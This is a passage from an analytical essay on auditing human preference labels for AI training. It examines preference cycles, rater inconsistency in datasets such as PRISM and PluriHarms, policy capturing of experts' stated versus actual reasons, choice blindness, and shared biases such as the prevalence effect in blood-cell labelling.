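Coherent experts can produce such contradictions only if the majorities are small enough. When three judgments cannot all be true, a coherent rater can hold at most two of them, so their average support cannot exceed two thirds. For a contradiction among $k$ judgments, the limit is $(k-1)/k$. If eight out of ten experts support each judgment in a three-way cycle, some of them must have contradicted themselves, and if all ten support each judgment, all ten must have.

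This inference holds only if the same experts judged every item. Datasets such as HealthBench assign different items to different small groups. Suppose one pair of physicians prefers A to B, a second pair prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Each pair agrees and the three labels contradict each other, yet all six physicians may have consistent preferences. An overseer who doesn't know who rated what can't distinguish this case from one in which individual experts contradict themselves.

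### Cycles in expert and AI preferences

The best recent evidence on cycles among experts comes from graphic design. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compare images from four AI models on nine criteria such as typography and colour. Each designer made all six pairwise choices for every prompt. A person choosing at random would produce at least one cycle in 62.5% of such sets, but the 3,600 sets in the released data contain none. The designers kept choosing until they had settled on a ranking, which may have removed some contradictions, so they may be less consistent in ordinary work.

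Depending on the criterion, the majority preferences of the five designers formed a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, or about 84 of 720 in total. Five designers ranking the images at random would produce a cycle on 21% of prompts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers shared a weak common ranking, with individual variation. Factions with opposed tastes should have produced more cycles than random ranking would.

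None of the 84 cycles shows that any designer was confused. With five coherent raters, at least two of the three majorities in a cycle must be three-to-two splits. An overseer who kept only the comparisons on which at least four designers agreed would therefore never see a three-way cycle. That absence would follow from the arithmetic alone, but the overseer could easily mistake it for evidence that the remaining labels were right.

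Individual AI judges do contradict themselves. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four of them on eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but a third to a half of the documents contained at least one. For one judge, the worst document had cycles in 30% of its triples. A judge with a low average cycle rate can therefore still have preferences that are close to useless on a few items. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

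These models are no longer current. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that, among 20 models, the more capable ones had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67 on one set of questions). This was partly because weaker models more often favoured a response because of its position.

Some cycles are not random errors. If a model had a single ranking and added random noise to it, and it chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it would choose A over C at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset it tested, so a single ranking with this kind of noise cannot explain the results. The models behaved more as if they switched between several rankings.

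Comparing experts' choices with their scores has exposed a larger problem than cycles have. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to assess AI-written legal work generated at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' pooled choices matched the intended order closely (average rank correlation 0.91), but their pooled rubric scores barely did (0.15). Individual judgments were much noisier. The version intended to be better won 67% of direct comparisons and 54% of comparisons between scores, where guessing would give 50%.

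The choices don't clearly justify discarding the scores, because they may have tracked something other than quality. The better versions were usually longer. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues reversed which version was longer and estimated that about 66% of the choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. This isn't necessarily a bias, since good legal work may need to be longer. The study shows that an overseer could get two quite different orderings from the same pool of experts, but not how often a lawyer's choices would contradict that lawyer's own scores, because no lawyer used both methods on the same task.

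Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, collected the data that this check needs. Fifteen experts on Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, scored and compared the same works. The experts agreed more on rankings derived from their comparisons than on rankings derived from their scores (0.80 against 0.70 on Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings). Experts use a five-point scale differently, so two who rank the paintings alike may still give them different scores. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to order the paintings and the scores to place them on the scale. The higher agreement doesn't prove that the comparisons were more accurate.

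### Inconsistent raters in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether raters contradict themselves, using two existing datasets whose raters were members of the public. They distinguish four types of response and argue that developers should ask whether a response expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

| Type | What lies behind the response | Example of one rater's scores for identical content |
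|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a wish to complete the task | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | A view assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | A faulty question or a misread task | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt |
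| Genuine preference | A real view, which may not be fully settled | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement |

Ghafouri and colleagues treat different answers to a repeated item as a sign of non-attitudes, and different answers to reworded items as a sign of constructed preferences. Sensitivity to order suggests that the rater is taking shortcuts. They also propose comparing a rater's answers across several items about the same value. If those answers show no pattern, the rater may have no settled position.

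In the first dataset, PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found that in 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the same person had scored replies to very similar prompts at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Many of these may not be contradictions, because only 65 of the 136 involved identical replies. In the other 71, one reply may simply have been better than the other. In 44 cases the prompt, reply and model were all the same, and the researchers classified these as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference.

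That classification depends partly on the researchers' own judgment. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. They acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently. Whatever the reason, some people gave very different scores to identical content.

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people recruited online rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar prompts and counted 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (36%) as inconsistent by the same 15-point standard. But only three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words. The other four differed in ways that should affect the rating, such as whether a question about gaining a child's trust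 online concerned children under 12 or teenagers. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies came from raters who correctly gave the worse prompt a clearly higher score.

The stricter results are more convincing. On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. On the other four pairs, the milder prompt scored more than 15 points above the worse one in 7.9% of the paired ratings.

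Rewording the reactor request also shifted the group's average from 80 to 65. Either the two requests weren't quite equivalent, or the wording biased many raters in the same direction. A panel that saw only one version could not have noticed the shift, however well its members agreed.

### Whether the removed ratings were wrong

The figure of 18.6% for flipped harm verdicts comes from a different measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores picked at random. A low ratio means the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

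They then split the raters at the median ratio and simulated panels of five, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The published 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two (28 of 150), so removing the less consistent half apparently changed only 11.3% of verdicts.

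The reported 13.2-point shift in average ratings needs a similar correction because it is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about half that much.

Even the smaller effect matters to an overseer, but it doesn't show that the removed ratings were wrong. Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model write eleven variants of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, then selected a mixture for their dataset. Prompts on the same theme should therefore often get different scores. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm, including a question from someone who wants to know which household objects to avoid. Another rater gives that question a 20 and gives a request for methods a 95. The first rater is more consistent by this measure, although the second has read the prompts more carefully.

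This could also explain why the less consistent raters gave lower harm scores on average. A rater who rates everything on a sensitive theme as harmful will have a low ratio and a high average, while one who looks for harmless exceptions will have a high ratio and a low average. Ghafouri and colleagues instead treat the pattern as evidence that unstable ratings bias the data towards permissiveness.

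Flips are also more likely because Li, Mire and colleagues drew 64% of the prompts from the three middle levels of harm, where a small change in the panel can move the majority across the 50-point line. Even if judgments of harm can be right or wrong, PluriHarms has no independent standard for checking the new verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

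### Deciding which judgment to drop

When agreed judgments contradict each other, at least one must be rejected, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Suppose raters agree that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Rejecting the first judgment leaves B ranked highest, rejecting the second leaves C, and rejecting the third leaves A. Logic gives no reason to prefer any of these rankings.

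Making the fewest changes that remove every contradiction may not bring a ranking closer to human scores. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* tried this on its AI judges' preferences. For three of the four judges, the repaired rankings matched human scores no better than a simple count of wins did. The cycles in the judges' preferences were more useful for finding documents on which a judge was unreliable.

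Choosing the right judgment to drop requires information from outside the cycle. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) repeatedly trains a reward model and tests it on labels that people have verified. It corrects or downweights the preferences in a cycle that contradict the resulting model. This gives a reason to drop one judgment rather than another, but the result can only be as good as the verified labels. If those labels came from experts with the same bias, the procedure may remove the only correct judgment.

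Sometimes overseers don't need to reject any of the judgments, because the raters were answering different questions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles in human preferences to different attributes dominating different comparisons. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) deliberately built such cycles by taking responses already scored on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness and letting a different quality decide each comparison. A physician might prefer A to B because B omits a warning, B to C because C is hard to follow, and C to A because A gives an outdated dose. All three observations can be true, and they become a contradiction only when the developer records each preference as "better overall". Asking the physician to rate safety, clarity and accuracy separately would recover the information that label leaves out.

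Changes over time can be legitimate too. A doctor who reads a new guideline between two sessions and corrects an earlier label will fail the repetition check, even though the new label is more accurate. Before rejecting such labels, an overseer can show the expert both answers and ask whether anything changed.

Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them. A rater who makes random mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no items will give the same answer twice only 82% of the time. A rater who always gets the same 10% of items wrong because of an outdated rule is equally accurate, but will repeat every answer and so look more reliable.

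A panel whose members all misread a criterion in the same way, such as taking "helpful" to mean only informative, can also pass every check in the table. To find such misreadings, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking raters in interviews how they understood the criterion. They also suggest testing whether different groups of raters respond differently to the same item, but this test would miss a misreading that every group shares.

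## Agreed judgments that do not follow from the reasons given

Experts' explanations can reveal a shared misreading that isn't visible in their labels. A *stated reason* is the explanation, rubric item or criterion that a rater gives for a judgment. Stated reasons are harder to use when they don't fit the judgment, because the judgment may be wrong, the reason may be wrong, or the expert may only have misdescribed how they decided.

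### Four kinds of mismatch

| Mismatch | Example | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sound verdict, poor reason | Physicians reject advice to take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin because ibuprofen "cancels out" warfarin. The real danger is bleeding. | Keep the label, but don't train a model on the explanation |
| Reason contradicts the verdict | Lawyers say that the response with the correct filing deadline should win, agree that only B has it, and choose A | Send the item back, without reversing the label |
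| Nobody mentions the factor that decided the verdict | Chemists say they chose the more accurate answers, but they nearly always chose the longer ones | Ask again with length equalised, and withhold the labels that length may have decided |
| Experts agree for incompatible reasons | One engineer rejects a design because a beam is too weak, another because the same beam is stronger than it needs to be | Treat the verdict as provisional until the experts settle which reason is right |

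A judgment can be correct even when the raters explain it badly. Many professionals remember that a combination of drugs is dangerous after they have forgotten why, so an overseer who discarded every badly explained judgment would lose some correct ones. But because a bad explanation doesn't support the judgment, the overseer needs other evidence for keeping it, such as a drug reference.

The lawyers' contradiction is the only one of these faults that an overseer can establish from a single item without knowing the field. The lawyers may have pressed the wrong button, or they may have left a reason out of their explanation. For example, if B states the right deadline but then advises the client to give up a good claim, A could be the better response, and reversing the label would introduce an error.

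Experts sometimes agree for incompatible reasons. *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) examined how British general practitioners decided whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs. Of the 34 doctors interviewed, 19 said they would be less likely to treat a smoker. Some thought treatment would waste money and effort because smoking was so much more dangerous than cholesterol. Others wanted to withhold the drug until the patient changed, which makes sense only if the drug is worth having. Another common view was that doctors needn't help people who won't help themselves, which isn't a medical reason. An overseer who saw only the verdicts would count all these doctors as agreeing.

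Different reasons are no problem if they are compatible. If one engineer finds a weak beam and another finds a missing support, either fault is enough to reject the design.

### Policy capturing

Researchers need a pattern across many items to show that an unmentioned factor decided an expert's verdicts. They can look for one with *policy capturing*, which involves recording the features of each item, using regression to estimate how strongly each feature predicts the expert's verdicts, and comparing these estimated weights with the ones the expert reports.

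Suppose a panel of chemists compares 100 pairs of answers. The overseer has planted an error in one answer of each pair and made the accurate answer longer in half the pairs and shorter in the rest.

| | Pairs | Panel chose the accurate answer | Panel chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate answer is longer** | 50 | 46 | 46 |
| **Accurate answer is shorter** | 50 | 12 | 38 |
| **Total** | 100 | 58 | 84 |

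Let $a$ be +1 if the first answer in a pair is the accurate one and −1 if it isn't, and let $l$ do the same for length. A logistic regression then models the probability $P$ that the panel chooses the first answer as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_a a + \beta_l l.$$

When the more accurate answer is also longer, the log-odds of choosing it are $\beta_a+\beta_l=\ln(46/4)\approx2.44$. When the less accurate answer is longer, the log-odds of choosing it are $\beta_l-\beta_a=\ln(38/12)\approx1.15$. Solving the two equations gives a weight of about 1.80 for length and 0.64 for accuracy. If the chemists rated the importance of accuracy at 9 out of 10 and that of length at 1, their ratings do not match their choices, in which length had nearly three times the weight of accuracy.

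The overseer still doesn't need to reject all 100 labels. In the top row of the table, the panel usually chose the accurate answer, whatever its motive. The overseer should first recheck the 38 labels for which the panel preferred a longer answer that contained an error.

Evans and colleagues asked practising doctors to rate how likely they were to prescribe for 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 cues such as age and cholesterol level, and then to say how much each cue had influenced them. Thirty-three doctors gave usable ratings.

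| Cue | Said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Ratings showed a significant effect (of 33) | Median stated importance (0–10) | Average regression weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Hypertension | 27 | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |
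| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |

The doctors said they used many more cues than had a detectable effect on their ratings. The counts of significant effects exaggerate this gap, because 130 cases are too few to detect a small weight. If the 13 cues explained half the variation in a doctor's ratings, a weight would have to be about 0.13 to reach significance. Some doctors therefore probably gave family history a small weight that the test missed. But the doctors said family history was almost as important as cholesterol, even though its average weight was only about a sixth of cholesterol's.

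The doctors' errors were mostly claims to have used cues that had not affected their decisions. When they said a cue had made no difference, they were usually right. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) suggests an explanation. When 30 family physicians chose which information to look at before deciding, their selections resembled their stated weights but not the weights that a regression estimated from their decisions. They may have accurately reported what they had read and assumed that it had affected their decisions.

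Policy capturing can also reveal a shared bias. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), a simple rule predicted the bail decisions of two courts better than a model in which judges weighed the relevant facts, as due process requires. The judges followed earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and previous courts, which were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases. Agreement among such judges therefore adds little information beyond those earlier decisions.

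The regression has limits as grounds for challenging experts. If the accurate answer had been longer in all 100 of the chemists' pairs, no calculation could have shown whether they were choosing for accuracy or length. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, faced this problem because it used real patient cases, in which symptoms tend to occur together. Separating the symptoms' effects takes many judgments, and nurses who must make too many may get bored and judge differently. A good prediction also doesn't show what an expert was thinking. Length may predict the chemists' choices because longer answers contain more of what a reader needs.

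### Finding the features automatically

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) automatically find candidate features in ordinary preference data, where nobody has planted errors or listed the features in advance. They train a small neural network to express the difference between two responses as a few features, such as "uses emojis", and have a language model name each one. A regression then estimates how each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a similar aim but asks language models to propose principles that would explain the labels. Movva and colleagues report that their method finds over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

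Most raters in the seven datasets studied were members of the public. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. An overseer who wants a safe model has grounds to reject votes against such refusals, even when the voters agree, and can find them by looking for comparisons where a refusal lost.

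Readers can easily mistake the estimates for the annotators' motives. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, even though three quarters of the annotators described themselves as left-leaning or centrist. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts.

Some of those annotators had explained their choices in writing, so Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 explanations with the features on which the two responses differed. The explanations matched at least one of four such features 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four random features absent from the pair. Many explanations therefore described a real difference between the responses. But someone inventing a reason would probably also pick one, so a match doesn't show that the difference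 decided the choice.

Applying the method to expert labels would be harder. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the text representations they use are unlikely to capture correctness. If an overseer ran the same regression on chemists' choices, accuracy would be missing from the features. The regression would then attribute some of accuracy's effect to any visible feature that tends to accompany it, such as citations, and the chemists' judgments could look superficial when they weren't.

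### Changing one feature at a time

A researcher can avoid much of this confusion by making two versions of an item that differ in one feature, then checking whether raters change their verdict without mentioning that feature in their reasons.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, did this with seven language models that screened job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. Another model proposed features that might matter and rewrote each application with and without them. A model may change its verdict by chance, but random changes should go equally often in each direction. Suppose adding a feature to 1,000 applications turns 60 rejections into approvals and 30 approvals into rejections. McNemar's test, which compares the two counts, gives a statistic of $(60-30)^2/(60+30)=10$. Chance would produce an imbalance at least that large less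 than twice in 1,000 trials.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a feature as unmentioned if a model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of loan applications that differed only by a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. Several models favoured female job candidates by 3 to 5 points. These models are no longer current, but the example shows that reading explanations one at a time is a weak check, because each explanation was plausible and only the comparison revealed the problem.

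Experts who saw two versions of the same case would notice what had changed, so experimenters usually show each version to a different group. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a realistic appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. Law professors expected the precedent to matter more. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

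Later experiments gave mixed results. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) tested 299 judges from seven countries and estimated that precedent again mattered less than irrelevant facts about the defendant, though the effect of precedent was barely detectable. But *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) found no sign that sympathy influenced 61 federal judges who decided a car accident case. An overseer who learns that some judges conceal or overlook a bias can't assume that a different panel, working on different cases, has the same bias.

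Sometimes a bias changes the reason along with the verdict. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, a team led by the orthopaedic surgeon Seth Leopold sent more than 200 trained peer reviewers one of two versions of a manuscript. Reviewers strongly preferred the version that reported a positive finding. They also rated its methods section higher, though the methods sections were identical. If a reviewer had recommended the paper "because the methods are strong", the reason would have supported the verdict, and an overseer who only compared the two would not have detected the bias. The size of this bias is uncertain. Discover magazine reported that a later test found a smaller effect, but its participants may have been unusually alert to the bias.

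### Choice blindness

Psychologists have long suspected that people work out their reasons after choosing. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences in quality that didn't exist.

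In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people would defend a choice they hadn't made. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, received the photograph and explained their choice. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph of the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. Failing to notice such a swap is called *choice blindness*. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts that some participants then praised features that only the swapped face had, while others described the face they had really chosen. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations of real and swapped choices didn't differ significantly in certainty, detail or emotion.

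Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to AI training. Fifty people recruited online, none chosen for expertise, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. On four trials per person, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and they had to explain why it was better. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Wu used language models to sort the explanations and then checked the results by hand.

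| Explanation | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Participant noticed the swap | 18 | Said that this wasn't the answer they had selected |
| Fitted the response they had originally chosen | 69 | Praised details about Columbus that the displayed response lacked |
| Fitted the swapped response | 42 | Praised a list of steps that only the displayed response contained |
| Too vague to fit either | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

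The 91% figure exaggerates how often people invented reasons. Only 42 of the 200 explanations (21%) clearly defended the response the participant had rejected. A larger number described the original choice, which suggests that many participants remembered what they had liked and either didn't notice the swap or chose not to mention it. Nine people didn't object during the task but described the manipulation afterwards. The 71 vague explanations would be useless to an overseer whether or not participants had invented them.

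Wu's participants may also have had little to defend. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%, so many of the comparisons were probably close. Wu also showed only one response on the explanation page, whereas professional platforms often keep both on screen. And because the swap came after the choice, the experiment says more about how people explain labels than about whether the labels were right. (In a separate experiment, Wu swapped labels in training data to measure the damage to reward models.)

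People can also accept a false record of their judgment without forgetting the original. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 participants rate faces on a ten-point scale and later showed them some of their ratings altered by three points. Participants missed about 41% of the changes. When they learned that some ratings had been altered and tried to recall their own, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials.

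None of these experiments tested professionals judging work in their own field. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* partly fills this gap. In that study, 32 family physicians tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues'. They recognised the policy they had stated no better than the one researchers had calculated from their decisions. This suggests that the policies professionals state aren't firmly held descriptions of how they work, but it doesn't show that professionals would fail to notice a swapped verdict.

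An overseer cannot assume that experts behave like lay people, or that they are simply better. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) gave the same case to 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools. The judges followed their sympathies rather than the law, and the students did the opposite.

### How much a reason is worth as evidence

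These findings lead to an objection to the whole approach. If experts often invent their reasons, the quality of a reason is only weak evidence of whether the verdict is right.

How likely a verdict is to be wrong when its stated reason is poor depends on whether the experts reported the reasons that moved them or invented reasons afterwards. Suppose that 90% of a panel's verdicts are right, and that when experts report their real reasons, 10% of right verdicts and 70% of wrong ones come with a poor reason. By Bayes' rule, a verdict with a poor reason then has about a 44% chance of being wrong. If the experts instead invent their reasons afterwards, and 30% of those reasons are poor whether the verdict is right or wrong, the chance stays at 10%.

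| Share of reasons that are invented | Verdict is right, given a poor reason | Verdict is right, given a good reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 96% |
| Half | 78% | 94% |
| All | 90% | 90% |

If experts never invent their reasons, a verdict backed by a poor reason is right only slightly more than half the time. If they invent half their reasons, the verdict is still right 78% of the time, so rejecting it would usually mean losing a correct label. It is still worth reviewing, because the poor reason raises the chance of an error from 10% to 22%.

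The objection has less force when someone can check the reason. A pharmacist might reject an answer on instinct and only afterwards work out that the dose is twice the legal maximum. That reason did not produce the judgment, but if the dose is that high, the answer is still dangerous. The overseer can verify the dose without knowing what the pharmacist was thinking. Courts similarly expect expert witnesses to show how their conclusions follow from the facts. If the reason is "It reads as more professional", the overseer has nothing to verify, so the reason's value depends entirely on how well the expert knows their own mind.

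Good evidence also shows that people can sometimes report accurately what influenced their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had members of the US public make 100 choices between homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to a person's choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Participants' reports were also more accurate than those of observers who had seen every choice, so participants weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

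Morris and colleagues argue that older studies underestimated people's self-knowledge because researchers assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes. Only 40% of Morris and colleagues' participants did so, and the rest used shortcuts. The same criticism applies to the regressions that Evans and colleagues fitted to doctors' ratings. But Morris and colleagues' participants had the nine attributes listed in front of them. A lawyer who reads two long memos has no such list, and if asked to write one, would be unlikely to include length or confident tone.

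### Committing to criteria before judging

An overseer can make invented reasons less likely by having raters set explicit criteria before they commit to a choice, as Wu recommends. An expert who writes "the correct deadline matters most" before reading either response can't have devised that criterion to justify preferring one of them. If the expert then chooses the response with the wrong deadline, the overseer can ask what changed.

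Fingerprint examiners who agree on a match may be relying on different evidence. In *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) had 170 practising examiners mark the features of a print from an unknown person before they saw the print to compare it with. Examiners could change their marks later, but the software recorded every change. The number of matching features an examiner marked strongly predicted that examiner's own verdict, but it was a much weaker predictor of other examiners' verdicts, because examiners differed widely in the features they marked on the same prints. Examiners also marked the matching features during the comparison, so some may have found more of them because they had already decided that the prints matched.

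Experts don't always follow the criteria they are committed to. Spamann and Klöhn's judges wrote reasons and were still swayed by the irrelevant characteristics, although writing reasons should encourage judges to deliberate and to follow the law more strictly, according to the theory in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*. The doctors in Plymouth knew that family history mattered but gave it little weight. Evans and colleagues thought that combining so many risks was too complex to do intuitively, and recommended clear guidelines and tools for calculating risk. An overseer following that advice would ask experts to judge each criterion separately and would combine the results by a fixed rule.

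Rejecting every judgment that conflicts with the stated criteria can discard good judgments, because experts often know more than they can put into criteria. In JudgmentBench, lawyers' choices matched the intended order of quality better than their rubric scores did, so rejecting every choice that conflicted with the rubric might have discarded the better labels.

The overseer can instead let experts depart from a criterion if they name what outweighed it, and then test that explanation on other items. If a lawyer says they preferred a response with the wrong deadline because the other response conceded a key point, they should also count that concession against responses to other items. If they never do, the concession probably didn't decide this case either.

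## How to detect a shared bias without an answer key

Experts who share a bias can still give coherent judgments and sensible reasons for them. To detect the bias without knowing the right answers, an overseer needs a comparison, such as between a group of raters exposed to the suspected cause and a group that wasn't. Recruiting more raters of the same kind doesn't provide that comparison.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, split a panel's error in a way that shows why. If $k$ raters score an item, the expected squared error of their average score is

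$$\mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k},$$

where $\mu$ is the bias they have in common, $V$ is the variance of each rater's remaining error, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between those remaining errors. Suppose experts score answers from 0 to 1, with $\mu=0.1$, $V=0.04$ and $\gamma=0.25$. The expected squared error is 0.05 for one expert and 0.023 for ten, and no panel can bring it below 0.02. Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows, and it is also the only one that makes raters disagree about an item.

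### Where shared biases come from

Shared training is the most obvious source of shared bias, as with the two toxicologists who learned the same outdated rule. Shared instructions can also bias raters who trained in different places. If a guideline requires physicians to fail any answer that doesn't recommend seeing a doctor, they will all fail good advice about treating a blister at home.

Pay can lead raters to hide their doubts and appear to agree. Suppose a platform pays a bonus for matching the majority. A chemist who is sure that an answer is dangerous, but expects 80% of colleagues to pass it, will usually earn the bonus by passing it too. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes workers in insecure jobs who comply with the requester rather than give their honest opinion because they fear losing income. Well-paid specialists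 may have less to fear, but they face the same incentive if a platform drops raters who often dissent.

Raters may also respond to the same surface feature of an answer. Length is the feature most often suspected, and in JudgmentBench it was associated with much of the apparent accuracy of the lawyers' choices.

Chatbots can introduce a shared bias in two ways. First, raters may secretly copy a chatbot's answers. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which as many as 40% of workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarising task. Second, the developer may show raters a model's label and ask them to check it. Munir and colleagues report that such raters tend to confirm any plausible suggestion, because disagreeing takes more work. In both cases, labels from ten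 raters may reflect little more than the output of one model.

The mix of cases that raters see is a less obvious source, and researchers have measured its effect most directly.

### Rare cases and the blood-cell experiments

People who rarely see a positive case become less likely to report one. Earlier researchers found this *prevalence effect* in radiology tasks and airport baggage screening. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined whether a majority vote removes it.

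They first reanalysed experiments in which undergraduates sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous ("blast") and non-cancerous ones. Three pathology professors had supplied the correct labels. In one experiment, 57 students began with batches in which half the cells were cancerous. Some then moved to batches with 10% cancerous cells and the rest to batches with 90%. The students knew the proportion in each batch and got no feedback on their answers.

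When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average. Epping and colleagues then drew one, three, five or seven students' answers for each image and took the majority. The miss rate rose with the number of votes, as in Condorcet's model when voters are wrong more than half the time. When 90% of the images showed cancerous cells, false alarms rose in the same way. In a second experiment with less extreme proportions (25%, 50% and 75%), extra votes reduced both misses and false alarms.

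Raw agreement would hide this problem, as it does whenever one label is rare. If raters miss 51% of the cancerous cells in such a batch and wrongly flag 3% of the others, two raters with independent errors still agree on about 90% of the cells.

The students' behaviour was partly reasonable. When nine cells in ten are healthy, "healthy" is the best guess for a cell that could be either. But a missed cancer usually does far more harm than a false alarm, and a developer building a cancer detector needs labels based on what each picture shows, regardless of how common healthy cells are in the batch.

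Epping and colleagues next ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. These users weren't professional raters either. The researchers split the app's users at random into four groups, and gave all of them the same target images, of which 20% showed cancerous cells. One image in three was instead a test image, after which the app revealed the correct answer. Scores on the test images decided the prizes. The groups differed in two ways:

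- For two groups, 20% of the test images were cancerous, matching the target images. For the other two, 50% were.
- Within each pair, one group answered yes or no, and the other used a slider to give the probability that the cell was cancerous.

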